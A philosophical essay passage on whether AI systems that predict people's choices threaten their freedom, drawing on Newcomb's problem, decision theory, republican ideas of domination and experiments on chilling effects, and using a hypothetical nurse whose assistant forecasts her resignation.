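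Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people give these answers because they don't fully accept the story. They gave each of 102 people one of two stories from the 2014 study. 94% said that Jill chose freely when the scientists in the story only predicted her vote, and nobody did when the scientists manipulated it. But 69% of those who thought the predicted vote was free also said that Jill could have voted for someone else after the brain activity that predicted her vote had occurred, which the story was supposed to rule out.

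A simpler story about which hand Jill would use to press a button produced a weaker effect. Only 24% of those who called her choice free said she could have used the other hand after the brain activity occurred, though 62% thought she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision. In a further experiment, people who read that scientists had predicted Jill's choice tended to agree that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still have chosen differently, with an average answer of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

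Earlier research also showed signs of this problem. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (2024) describes a study that used a story in which a supercomputer works out, 20 years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on January 26, 2195. In a pilot, some participants thought the story was impossible because Jeremy must have free will.

So it isn't clear that most people think we would still have free will if our choices could be predicted perfectly. This matters less for AI systems, whose predictions are far from perfect. Some participants imagined that scientists could predict Jill well but that she could still do something else, which is quite close to Nora's situation. Their answers are good evidence that people distinguish between predicting a choice and controlling it, as Lipton does. But Jill had agreed to wear the scanner, so we can't infer from her story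 how people feel about forecasts made without their knowledge. And none of these studies can establish whether people have free will.

### Aaronson's prediction machine

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds perfect prediction more troubling. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he imagines a machine that predicts all of Alice's future choices and lets her check its predictions afterwards. If a choice is partly random, the machine gives exactly the right probabilities. He finds it hard to see why we would still say Alice had free will if such a machine existed.

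Scott Aaronson doesn't equate free will with unpredictability. He thinks science probably can't settle whether people have free will, so he asks about a narrower property that he calls Knightian freedom, after the economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can reliably express in probabilities. A person has it if no physically possible technology could learn enough about her, without destroying her, to give reliable probabilities for what she will do. A radioactive atom lacks it, because although physicists can't say when the atom will decay, they know the exact probabilities.

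People might have this freedom because of quantum mechanics. According to the no-cloning theorem, nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If tiny quantum details in the brain sometimes determine whether a neuron fires, and that neuron affects a decision, a scanner might be unable to read those details without changing them. Aaronson is sceptical of this picture, but he thinks future research in neuroscience and physics could test it.

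One objection Aaronson considers is that advertisers and others already find people depressingly predictable. In reply, he imagines a machine that correctly predicts which dinners, films and socks people will choose, but regularly misses their most important decisions. He suspects it would weaken most people's sense of freedom only slightly. Today's systems are somewhat like this machine, since they predict routines much better than how a life will go. Aaronson concedes, though, that if people run on autopilot almost all the time, their capacity for freedom may not matter much.

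Another objection is that the weather is also unpredictable, yet nobody calls it free. Aaronson replies that the weather's unpredictability is probably the ordinary kind, which probabilities can describe. If a supercomputer calculates a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year, adding one butterfly will hardly change that figure, because the calculation already averages over countless other disturbances. In a brain, however, a tiny change could plausibly make a neuron fire and greatly alter the probability of a life-changing decision.

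In the objection Aaronson takes most seriously, an AI program converses as well as a human and breaks ties between roughly equal options using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If the gerbil is unpredictable in the right way, the program seems to have Knightian freedom, but it loses that freedom as soon as someone unplugs the box. It seems absurd that a gerbil which knows nothing about the program's decisions could make them free. Aaronson answers that the gerbil and the computer are easy to separate, while the noise in a brain may be inseparable from its thinking. But this doesn't explain why the noise would make a person freer. If Nora leaves her job because of the hours and the pay, an unmeasurable event in one of her neurons doesn't make the decision any more hers.

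Even if Aaronson is right, his proposal gives AI developers little reason to limit how accurately their systems predict people. Knightian freedom depends on whether physics allows a complete prediction machine, so a company that declined to build one wouldn't make anybody freer. An assistant that uses Nora's messages to estimate her chance of resigning is far from such a machine. Aaronson also argues that a perfect predictor would amount to a second copy of the person, but that raises a different problem, about what might happen to the copy.

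### Treating someone's future as open

Véliz argues in a 2021 Wired essay and her 2026 book *Prophecy* that respecting people means treating their future as open. On this view, a forecast about someone can be disrespectful even if it leaves their free will intact. In the interview *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she says it would be a "tragedy" to know exactly where you will be and what you will be doing in a year, because your destiny would be sealed. She points out that people such as Rosa Parks and Marie Curie defied the odds, and thinks people should fight for justice even if they have a 1% chance of winning.

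One of her examples shows what is right about this view. When the pandemic prevented British students from taking their exams, the government used an algorithm to predict their grades. Students protested, and the government backed down. Even if the algorithm had been accurate for most students, someone who would have done better than predicted had no chance to show it. In another conversation, *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she describes a job applicant whom an algorithm judges unemployable. If every company uses much the same algorithm, nobody hires him, and the forecast looks correct. In both cases, though, an institution acted on the forecast rather than only making it.

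Friends predict each other constantly without disrespect. Maya knows that Nora will order the noodles, arrive ten minutes late and cry at her brother's wedding. She is also sure that Nora would never lie to a patient, and Nora would be hurt if Maya thought there was an even chance of it. Such predictions are part of knowing someone well. Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, Véliz's summary of her book, calls the ability to predict what people will do a sign of "manipulation and tyranny". But Maya has no more control over what Nora orders than the smartwatch researchers had over the conversations they predicted. As Véliz points out, it is easy to predict where someone will be tomorrow if you put him in jail, but a person whose movements are easy to predict can still be free.

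The gambler is a harder case because the forecast about him is unflattering. His friends all expect him to lose the money at the racetrack, but a good friend would still try to talk him out of betting. She makes the prediction but treats his future as open. How much respect she shows him depends on whether she tries to reason with him, not on how accurate her prediction is.

People can also predict their own behavior while treating their futures as open. White gives the example of a woman who knows that she usually ends up saying something cruel on phone calls with her mother. She is able to be kind, but it may be best for her not to call on Mother's Day. White argues that people need such predictions to manage their own flaws, but shouldn't use them as an excuse to exploit those flaws.

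Véliz advises treating predictions as "invitations for defiance". Before their 1971 fight, Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would give him no contest. By her account, this made Frazier fight harder than ever, and he won. But Nora can't set out to defy a forecast that stays in a closed file, and it can't discourage her either. Véliz's advice therefore supports telling Nora about the forecast more than it supports never making one.

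Her argument is therefore stronger against institutions that use forecasts instead of waiting to see what people do than against prediction alone. But the assistant still differs from a friend in an important way. Maya can tell Nora what she expects, Nora can argue with her, and each can predict the other about equally well. The company that runs Nora's assistant has a system that can predict far more about her than she can about the company. Even if this leaves her will entirely free, it could give the company an advantage whenever their interests conflict.

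## Newcomb's problem and the power of a predictor

The company that runs Nora's assistant can profit from predicting her only if somebody acts on the prediction. Newcomb's problem reduces this situation to two boxes and a predictor. The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and restated it in later lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*.

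Suppose Nora is given two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the second. A being whose predictions she trusts has already predicted her choice. It put the million in the second box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. She knows all this, and nobody can change the contents now.

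| | The being predicted one box | The being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nora takes only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Nora takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential reasoner judges each act by what it would be evidence of. The being almost certainly predicted Nora's choice, so she will almost certainly get the million if she takes only the second box and $1,000 if she takes both. By this reasoning, she should take one box.

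A causal reasoner chooses between acts by what each would cause. Nothing Nora does now can change whether the million is in the box. Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more in each column of the table, so she should take both.

In 1969 Nozick supported the causal side with cases like this one. Suppose the same genes incline people towards a certain career and also give them a disease. If Nora chose that career, her choice would be evidence that she had the genes. But turning the career down wouldn't remove them, so it would be absurd to turn it down for that reason.

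Causal theorists have to accept that the people who follow their advice end up poorer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both boxes, but grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

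### How accurate the predictor has to be

The evidential argument doesn't need a nearly perfect predictor. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice Nora makes. Let s be the sure sum in the first box and L the large sum that may be in the second. If she takes one box, she gets L only if the prediction is right, so she can expect pL on average. If she takes both, she gets s for certain, and L as well if the prediction is wrong, which comes to s + (1 − p)L. One box is better if

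pL > s + (1 − p)L

which is the same as

p > 1/2 + s/(2L)

With sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, p has to exceed only 0.5005. With $1 and $3, it has to exceed two thirds, because the guaranteed sum is a third of the larger one.

So a predictor that is barely better than a coin toss can matter a great deal when one prize is much larger than the other. If the being is right 51% of the time, people who take one box get $510,000 on average, and people who take both get $491,000. Causal theorists can accept these averages, but they deny that the averages give Nora a reason to leave $1,000 behind. If the prizes are $1 and $3 instead, taking both boxes is the better bet even when the being is right 60% of the time, since people who take both average $2.20 and people who take one average $1.80. A general cap on accuracy at, say, 55% would therefore be too loose for some situations and needlessly strict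 for others.

Nozick instead fixed the being's accuracy and varied the amount in the first box. If the being is right 99% of the time, an evidential reasoner should take only the second box as long as the first contains less than $980,000. He observed that hardly anyone is comfortable following one kind of reasoning at every amount. People who take one box in the original problem hesitate to leave $900,000 behind, and people who take both hesitate when the first box contains only $1. He concluded that both kinds of reasoning deserve some weight.

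If evidential reasoning gets a weight of w and causal reasoning gets 1 − w, the threshold becomes 1/2 + s/(2wL). Someone who gave evidential reasoning only a tenth of the weight would still take one box in the original problem if the being was right more than 50.5% of the time. A weak predictor can therefore influence people who mostly reject the evidential argument.

The formula assumes that the being is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. Otherwise, even a high overall accuracy may give no reason to take one box. Suppose 70 of 100 people take one box, and the being predicts one box for everyone. It is right 70% of the time, but it puts a million in everybody's second box, so Nora should take both on either argument.

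Predicting from demographic groups wouldn't be enough either, at least for someone who knows the prediction is made that way. Suppose younger people take one box more often, and the being puts a million in the second box for everyone under thirty and nothing for anyone older. If Nora is forty and knows this rule, she knows the second box is empty whatever she does. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) excludes such cases by requiring that nothing Nora knows about herself changes how accurate she expects the prediction to be, given her choice. The being therefore needs information about her choice beyond what she can work out from facts such as her age, which is close to requiring individual lift.

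Neal argues that Newcomb's problem is not science fiction, as some philosophers claim, because someone could build a modestly accurate predictor today by examining people and using ordinary statistical patterns. He thinks 57 years of debate have gone badly because philosophers rarely imagined a concrete predictor. He thinks people who face a modestly accurate one should take both boxes. He reaches a different answer for nearly perfect predictors because he believes they would have to simulate the person's thoughts.

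### How a predictor profits

Many predictors gain from their predictions, unlike the being in Newcomb's problem. In the game of matching pennies, Nora and an opponent each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins together. She pays him one unit if the coins match, and he pays her one if they don't. An opponent who can't predict her breaks even on average. If he predicts her correctly 60% of the time and plays the side he predicts, he wins an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units a round. Even at 51%, he wins an average of 0.02 units a round, or about 20 units over 1,000 rounds.

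Such an opponent may not need to know much about Nora in particular. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting each player's next move from their past moves and data on other players. By October 2020, after about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. That is a profit of about 0.23 units a round, excluding draws. Limiting individual lift would not stop an opponent from exploiting habits that most people share.

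In these games, Nora can protect herself by choosing at random. If she tosses her coin instead of turning it, no opponent can beat her in the long run. This defence is much less useful when she cares which option she chooses. Suppose she would stay at the hospital for a $2,000 raise, and the hospital would pay up to $6,000 to keep her. If it doesn't know her minimum, it might offer $4,000 to be safe, but if it can predict what she will accept, it can offer $2,000. She could make herself unpredictable by tossing a coin to decide whether to accept, but then half the time she would leave a job she wanted to keep.

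Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an offer that takes money from someone who reasons causally. A seller has two boxes, and Nora may buy one for $1 or buy nothing. Yesterday the seller predicted Nora's choice and put $3 in each box she predicted Nora wouldn't buy. Both know that the seller's predictions are right 75% of the time, and Nora can't choose at random.

If Nora buys a box for $1, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3. The box is worth $0.75 on average, so she loses $0.25 on average. An evidential reasoner therefore does not buy one.

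A causal reasoner treats the contents as fixed and asks how likely each box is to contain money, without counting her own choice as evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller expected her to buy the first box, a 40% chance for the second, and a 20% chance for neither. Each box then has a 60% chance of containing $3 and seems to be worth $1.80. Her estimates could be different, but the seller leaves at most one box empty, so at least one box must seem at least 50% likely to contain money, which makes it worth $1.50 or more. The causal reasoner buys that box. As soon as she has paid, she can see that it is probably empty. If the seller repeats the offer every day with a new prediction, and Nora reasons this way each time, she will lose about $25 over 100 purchases.

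The scheme works at any accuracy above 50%, not just 75%, if the seller adjusts the prize. At 60%, she can offer any prize between $2 and $2.50. With a prize of $2.25, the causal reasoner still thinks at least one box is worth more than its price, but the seller pays out only $0.90 on average for every dollar she takes in.

The seller can also turn Nora's likely loss into a certain one. Suppose the offer is due on Tuesday, and on Monday the seller lets Nora cancel it for $0.20. On Monday, Nora, as a causal reasoner, treats her Tuesday choice as something to predict. She expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so she pays the $0.20, although she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

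Defenders of causal reasoning have several replies. One is that Nora could toss a coin to decide which box to buy. If the seller has put $3 in one of them, she makes an average profit of $0.50. But a seller who can see that Nora is tossing a coin could respond by emptying both boxes. Another reply is to change the theory so that, if Nora has no idea which box is empty, she judges each one by the most pessimistic of several reasonable estimates. She would then buy neither box, and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

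Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox causal decision theory. It is less dangerous to people than to software that buys things on someone's behalf. Few people follow a decision theory so strictly, and anyone who notices that she keeps losing can stop. But as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, a seller who has the code of a program that doesn't randomize can predict it perfectly.

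The offer also shows that a seller can profit from prediction without lying or hiding the rules. In a variant that Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest, a third party makes the prediction and fills the boxes. The seller makes the same profit, even though she knows no more about the contents than Nora does.

### When it pays to be predictable

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which being predictable helps. Suppose Nora's car breaks down in the desert. The only other driver around is willing to take her home for $1,000, but Nora can't pay until they get there. She is a hopeless liar, so the driver can tell whether she would pay. If Nora always does what is best for herself, she won't pay once she is home. The driver realises this and leaves her in the desert. If Nora keeps her promises even when breaking them would be better for her, she gets the lift.

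Evidential reasoning doesn't solve this problem. Once Nora is home, she knows that the driver has rescued her, so keeping the money would no longer be evidence that she will be stranded. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why she should pay according to a newer theory, functional decision theory. When Nora makes her promise in the desert, she has to predict what she will do at home. If her way of making decisions leads her not to pay, she will predict this and can't honestly promise to pay. Most people would pay without needing a theory, because they had promised to.

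The driver's accuracy matters here too. Suppose 200 people break down over the years, and half of them would pay. Each rescue costs the driver $600 in fuel and lost time. If she can't tell people apart, a rescue brings in $500 on average, so she leaves everyone behind. If she judges people correctly 80% of the time, she trusts 80 of the honest travellers and 20 of the dishonest ones. A rescue from this group brings in $800 on average, so she rescues all 100.

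Now suppose a rule caps her accuracy at 55%. Only 55 of every 100 people she trusts would pay, so a rescue would bring in $550 on average, and she would again leave everyone behind. The cap would strand 80 people who would have kept their word. It wouldn't help the dishonest travellers either, since 20 of them would also lose their lift.

Being predictable can also protect someone from threats. Nozick points out that it can be useful to convince others that we will stick to our aims even when a threat makes doing so worse for us, because they may then not threaten us. If a blackmailer can tell that Nora would never pay, he has little to gain by threatening her.

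Matching pennies differs from these cases because the predictor's interests conflict with those of the person predicted. The opponent can win only if Nora loses, while the driver and an honest traveller both gain from the trip. A cap on accuracy would weaken the opponent, but it would also stop the driver from helping people who deserve her trust.

### If nobody acts on the prediction

In all the cases where Nora loses, somebody acts on a prediction about her. The being leaves a box empty, the opponent turns his coin, the hospital lowers its offer, and the driver leaves her behind. If the predictions were just as accurate but nobody acted on them, Nora would lose nothing. Suppose the being writes down a perfect prediction, then tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the second box. Nora's choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so an evidential reasoner would take both boxes,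 just as a causal reasoner would. Similarly, an opponent who knows what Nora will do next but tosses his coin instead of choosing a side wins nothing on average.

These puzzles therefore show how valuable a prediction can be to someone who uses it, but not that prediction alone is harmful. When Naito and Shirado gave people a version of Newcomb's problem with a supposed AI predictor, the losses came from participants' beliefs, not from any prediction.

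### Unused power as domination

Perhaps Nora is already worse off if somebody *could* use the prediction against her. This argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Republicans argue that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because even if the master never interferes, the slave can do as he likes only with the master's permission. On this view, a person isn't free just because every door is open. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's further requirement "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without consequences for himself.

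In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes domination as the power to interfere in someone's choice more or less at will, even if that power is never used. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. For example, an employer who is able to fire people for their political opinions may let them speak freely at election time, but they still speak only with the employer's permission.

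Nora could be subject to such power without knowing about it. Pettit says that people can discover afterwards that someone had dominated them. Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, applies the same idea to personal information and argues that losing privacy can subject someone to dominating power even if she is unaware of the loss and nobody interferes with her. If that is right, the closed file might have made Nora less free in March, even though nothing happened to her.

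But being able to predict someone doesn't by itself give you the power to interfere with her choices. A stranger who knew exactly what Nora would do in June, but had no way to reach her or anyone she deals with, couldn't remove or misrepresent any of her options. The hospital can interfere with her choices because it can stop training her or give her worse shifts. It has this power whether or not it can predict her, though a forecast would help it decide when to use the power and on whom.

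Prediction adds more to the power to manipulate someone. A company that wants to manipulate Nora would find a forecast that she will resign less useful than a forecast of how she would react to each of several messages. If it knows which description of another job would put her off applying, it can choose that description. The company would then be using the forecast to interfere, and a more accurate forecast would make the interference more likely to work.

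Pettit also requires that the dominating party know about its power, since an agent that doesn't know it can interfere can't really use that power. So if the hospital doesn't know that Nora's file exists, the file doesn't help it dominate her. The company that runs the assistant does know what its product can do. But if it could ask the assistant for a forecast about Nora at any time, it has nearly the same power before the forecast is made as afterwards. The argument from domination therefore counts mainly against somebody having unchecked control over the ability to make such forecasts. It gives little reason to object to a prediction in a file that only Nora can open.

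One objection is that AI systems can't dominate anyone because they don't have wills. Hamilton attributes this view to Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think that government by algorithm could even reduce domination by leaving officials less discretion. But they accept that an algorithm might carry out the will of the people who made it. In Nora's case, the company's managers can decide what the assistant does, which is enough for domination.

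A more serious objection is that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is possible. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* attributes this objection to people who understand freedom as non-interference. As Goldwater explains, the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer accept that, on their view, whether a slave suffers interference is a matter of probability. Pettit rejects this as an explanation of why the slave is unfree. Republicans hold that a master who becomes kinder makes interference less likely but does not make his slaves free.

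If every possibility of interference counted as domination, though, domination would be everywhere. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who still secretly controls a nuclear missile. The general makes everybody less safe, but it seems odd to say that he makes them less free. Maya could also use what she knows about her friend Nora to manipulate her, but it would be absurd to call every close friendship domination.

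Pettit can answer at least the point about friends, because he doesn't demand complete protection. He asks whether people have enough security to look each other in the eye without good reason to be afraid or deferential. Laws can provide that security, but social norms and the prospect of losing other people's respect are sometimes enough. Maya would lose a friend if she manipulated Nora, and Nora could manipulate her in return. The company would risk much less by manipulating Nora, especially if she would never find out. Pettit also gives probability some weight, since he and Frank Lovett say in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that institutions should make non-domination as probable as possible.

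Even someone who cares only about the probability of interference has reason to worry about unused predictions, because a useful forecast gives its owner a motive to use it. Oesterheld and Conitzer make this point about their offer. They argue that people may never meet the being in Newcomb's problem, but if a way of reasoning leads someone to hand over money voluntarily, others have an incentive to put her in a situation where she will. Similarly, a company that can predict the lowest raise Nora would accept could sell that prediction to the hospital. The more accurate the prediction, the more the hospital would pay for it, and the less likely it is to remain unused.

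Pettit contrasts domination with what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination, which means standing below someone in a social hierarchy. In Kolodny's view, people are subordinated only if they are aware of the difference in power, and only by other individuals with whom they have a genuine relationship. A company's secret forecast about Nora meets neither condition. If subordination is the main reason to object to unequal power, as Kolodny thinks, Nora has no grounds to complain about the unopened file.

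I find Pettit's account more convincing, because Nora would have reason to object to the company's power even if she learned of it only years later. But his account supports limits on the company's control more than limits on accuracy. The seller could still profit from predictions that were right only 60% of the time, so a less accurate assistant would leave the company with some power over Nora. If the company set the accuracy limit itself and could lift it whenever it liked, Nora would still depend on its goodwill. She would be better protected by rules that the company can't change alone, such as a law against selling forecasts about her to her employer, with inspections and a right to sue.

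## How people change when they think they are being predicted

A law against selling forecasts could protect Nora from the hospital, but she might still behave differently because she thinks her assistant can predict her. She might stop reading job adverts on her phone, or turn down an interview because she assumes her manager already expects her to go. She could do this even if the assistant had never made a forecast about her. The most direct evidence that people react this way comes from experiments that used a fake predictor.

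### Newcomb's problem with a pretend predictor

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* turned Newcomb's problem into a game for real money, with a guaranteed $1 in Box A and either $3 or nothing in Box B. The researchers, Naito and Shirado, told players that Box B already held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that they would take only that box. They didn't say how accurate the system was, and no system made predictions in any of the studies. In Study 1, the program put $3 in Box B for everyone, so players who took only Box B earned $1 less than if they had taken both.

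Altogether, 1,305 people took part in four studies. In Studies 1 and 2, some players faced the same boxes but read that a random device had decided what was in Box B. In Study 3, people said what they would do in three imaginary situations with a similar structure.

| Study | What people read about the predictor | Took only Box B, or the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI system | 41.0% |
| 1 | Random picker wheel | 26.0% |
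| 2 | AI system | 45.0% |
| 2 | AI system, after a chat with it | 42.0% |
| 2 | Random generator, with or without practice draws | 15.3% |
| 3 (imaginary) | Human expert | 36.6% |
| 3 (imaginary) | AI system | 26.7% |
| 3 (imaginary) | No predictor | 10.6% |

The chat in Study 2 was meant to make the predictor more convincing. GPT-4.1 asked players about the last expensive thing they had bought, whether they believed in luck and how they would feel about losing a bet. It then described their personality and was instructed to finish by saying that it knew what they would do next. The chat made no significant difference, since calling the predictor an "AI system" was already convincing enough.

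Across the first two studies, the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar were 3.39 times as high with the supposed AI as with a random device. Naito and Shirado put the cost at 10.7 to 42.9% of earnings, depending on what the pretend predictor puts in Box B. About 43% of the players who faced an AI took only Box B, giving up the dollar. If Box B always contains $3, those players get $3 instead of $4, and the whole group's average falls from $4 to $3.57. If it is always empty, they get nothing instead of $1, and the average falls from $1 to $0.57. Both percentages compare the AI group with people who always take both boxes. This exaggerates the effect of mentioning AI, since about 18% of the players who faced a random device also gave up the dollar. Compared with the random-device group, the AI group earns about 6.5 to 30% less.

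One of the imaginary situations is close to Nora's. A job applicant has interviewed with a company that makes offers only to people it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The company has already decided when a second, equally attractive company invites the applicant to interview. Declining can't improve the applicant's chances with the first company, but some people said they would decline. People were more likely to make this kind of choice when the predictor was an experienced human than when it was an AI, so a rule that applied only to AI systems would leave much of the effect in place. But some people may not have accepted that the decision was final. In another situation, about freelance work, one person wrote that the AI "will screen me out if I try to apply to both", although it had already done the screening.

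### Why people gave up the dollar

In Study 2, players thought on average that the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the random generator. That is less than the two thirds needed to justify giving up the dollar, even by evidential reasoning. A minority could have had much more faith in the AI, but players who took one box didn't give clearly higher estimates of its accuracy than players who took both.

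Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how much they treat their final choice as evidence of what they were always going to do. Someone who sees her choice that way may feel that taking both boxes would mean the AI had foreseen it. Their statistical model, which combined evidential and causal reasoning, explained the choices slightly better than evidential reasoning alone. The model gave evidential reasoning more weight when the predictor was an AI, but there was only an 83% chance that this difference was real. The experiments therefore show that mentioning an AI predictor changes what people choose, but not how it changes their reasoning.

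Some players were trying to outwit the AI. One explained that the AI would have seen how risk-averse they were and expected them to take both boxes, so they took only Box B. If the AI had predicted both boxes, Box B would be empty and the player would leave with nothing. Such choices don't fit well with the idea that belief in a predictor narrows the futures people consider, since these players deliberately chose the future they thought the AI had ruled out. Players who believed in free will were no less likely to give up the dollar than players who didn't. Players who knew more about AI were more likely to give it up, which counts against the idea that only people who misunderstand the technology react this way.

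### Predictions that make themselves true

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and both boxes for the other half. Box B was therefore always empty for the second group, and the share of those players who took only Box B fell from about half to 30.6%. That was still twice the share who did so with a random generator in Study 2. Naito and Shirado say this effect survives five failed predictions in a row. However, players had seen only four results when they made their last choice, and the predictions had failed only for those who had taken Box B alone.

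Across both groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI never changed its predictions. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The money in this game is enough to explain the rise, because a player who keeps finding Box B empty has a good reason to take the sure dollar, whatever she thinks of the AI.

A prediction can also come true because the person believes it. Suppose Nora has a 20% chance of leaving her job if she hears no forecast, and hearing one adds half the forecast figure to that chance. If the assistant tells her "40%", her chance becomes 20 + 20 = 40%. If it tells 100 nurses like her the same thing, about 40 of them leave and its forecasts look perfectly calibrated, though only about 20 would have left without the forecast. Detecting this effect would require a second group of nurses who heard no forecast, because the forecasts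 given to the first group match what happened.

### The chilling effect

Outside such games, researchers have mostly studied how people behave when they think somebody is collecting data about them. In the summer of 2020, after the US president suspended renewals of some work visas, a graduate student wrote on Twitter that they had wanted to comment on the news but kept quiet because they would soon need to renew their own visa. Büchi, Festic and Latzer, in *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (2022), use this case to introduce the chilling effect, in which people hold back from lawful behaviour because they feel watched or fear later consequences. They study dataveillance, in which companies and states automatically and continuously collect and analyse digital traces.

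They break the effect down into steps:

1. Something reminds a person of dataveillance, such as news of a data scandal or an advert that matches an earlier search.
2. She feels more strongly that somebody is watching her.
3. She thinks it more likely that posting or searching will have bad consequences for her.
4. Posting or searching then seems less of a good idea, and she becomes less inclined to do it.

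None of these steps requires anyone to be watching, and Büchi and colleagues say that the belief that one is being watched can deter people "regardless of the factual extent of dataveillance". They also suggest that people recover after each scandal but not completely, so a series of scandals could gradually make a whole society more guarded. Nobody has yet followed people for long enough to test this.

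The first measurements of actual behaviour came after June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles before and after the leak. Views of articles related to terrorism fell by 20%, according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. Marthews and Tucker found that people also made fewer Google searches for terms that might embarrass them or get them into trouble with the government. Unlike most research in this field, these studies recorded what people did and not just what they said. But the news reached everyone at about the same time, so it is hard to rule out other causes for these declines. Searches on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that doesn't profile its users, increased after the leak, so some people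 may have switched search engines instead of giving up those searches.

Surveys suggest that many people limit what they do online. Büchi and colleagues surveyed 1,202 Swiss internet users in 2018 and 2019, and 45% agreed that they didn't always share their opinions online because such traces could harm them. Only 20% said the same about looking up certain topics. However, each question combined the behaviour with a reason for it, so someone who stays quiet online mainly because she dislikes arguments might still have agreed.

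### A six-week experiment in Switzerland

Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), tested the effect with random assignment. For six weeks in 2023, 827 people, representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, received 19 prompts to read a short notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, a participant had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned dataveillance. For example, one version of an article reported new abortion bans in US states, while the other reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because they feared the authorities would use their data to enforce such bans. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people read news online.

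After each article, participants rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online. The researchers also invited them to search for information about the topic and paste in a link. For some topics, the researchers asked a personal question too, such as whether participants had been vaccinated against COVID. Participants could refuse either request by saying they didn't feel comfortable.

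The same person was a little more guarded after reading about dataveillance than after reading the other kind of article. Comfort with sharing opinions was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. The odds of feeling comfortable were 13% lower for searching and 23% lower for answering the personal question. Someone who would normally feel comfortable searching 70% of the time would instead feel comfortable about 67% of the time. The effect on sharing opinions varied a good deal, and a few people seem to have become more comfortable after reading about surveillance.

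People who happened to read more of the dataveillance articles over the six weeks were not reliably more guarded overall than people who read fewer. They were somewhat less comfortable searching, but the differences in sharing opinions and answering personal questions could easily have been chance. Festic and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chilling is mainly a momentary reaction. The result may also reflect the study's design. Each article had a 70% chance of appearing in its dataveillance version, so most people got between 11 and 15 of the 19 in that version, and the researchers were comparing people with very similar experiences.

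It is less clear that the articles worked by making people feel watched. They raised agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, less than a quarter of the drop in comfort with sharing opinions. Articles on two topics didn't raise it at all, and the researchers left those topics out of the analysis. An article about the authorities using period-tracking data gives a reader a specific reason not to discuss her periods online, even if she feels no more watched. Some of this caution may be sensible, just as it would be sensible for Nora not to look for jobs on a hospital computer.

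Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, surveyed 898 people and found that those who noticed dataveillance more often, or expected worse consequences from being active online, reported holding back more. Feeling a strong need to communicate online, or thinking that others expected it, didn't weaken these links. The links were small, and a survey at a single point in time can't show which came first. The respondents had also just taken part in the six-week experiment, so this isn't independent confirmation. Expecting bad consequences helped explain why people who noticed dataveillance held back from searching, but not from other online activities, although this expectation is central to Büchi and colleagues' model for every kind of behaviour.

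Other studies found no chilling effect. Festic and colleagues describe an experiment in which teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour, and those who learned facts about it reported less chilling over time. In Hong Kong, a survey before and after the national security law came into force found no direct effect on what people expressed on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they protected their privacy more carefully and became more politically active.

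### Being watched and being predicted

Nearly all the research on chilling effects is about being watched, not being predicted, and the two can call for different responses. If Nora thinks somebody can see her searches, she can protect herself by not searching for jobs, but this will protect her much less if she thinks a model can work out her plans from her shift swaps and other people's data. She might then stop bothering to hide anything, or act out of character to mislead the model. So we can't infer from the Swiss results how much people would change if they thought they were being predicted, or even whether they would become more cautious.

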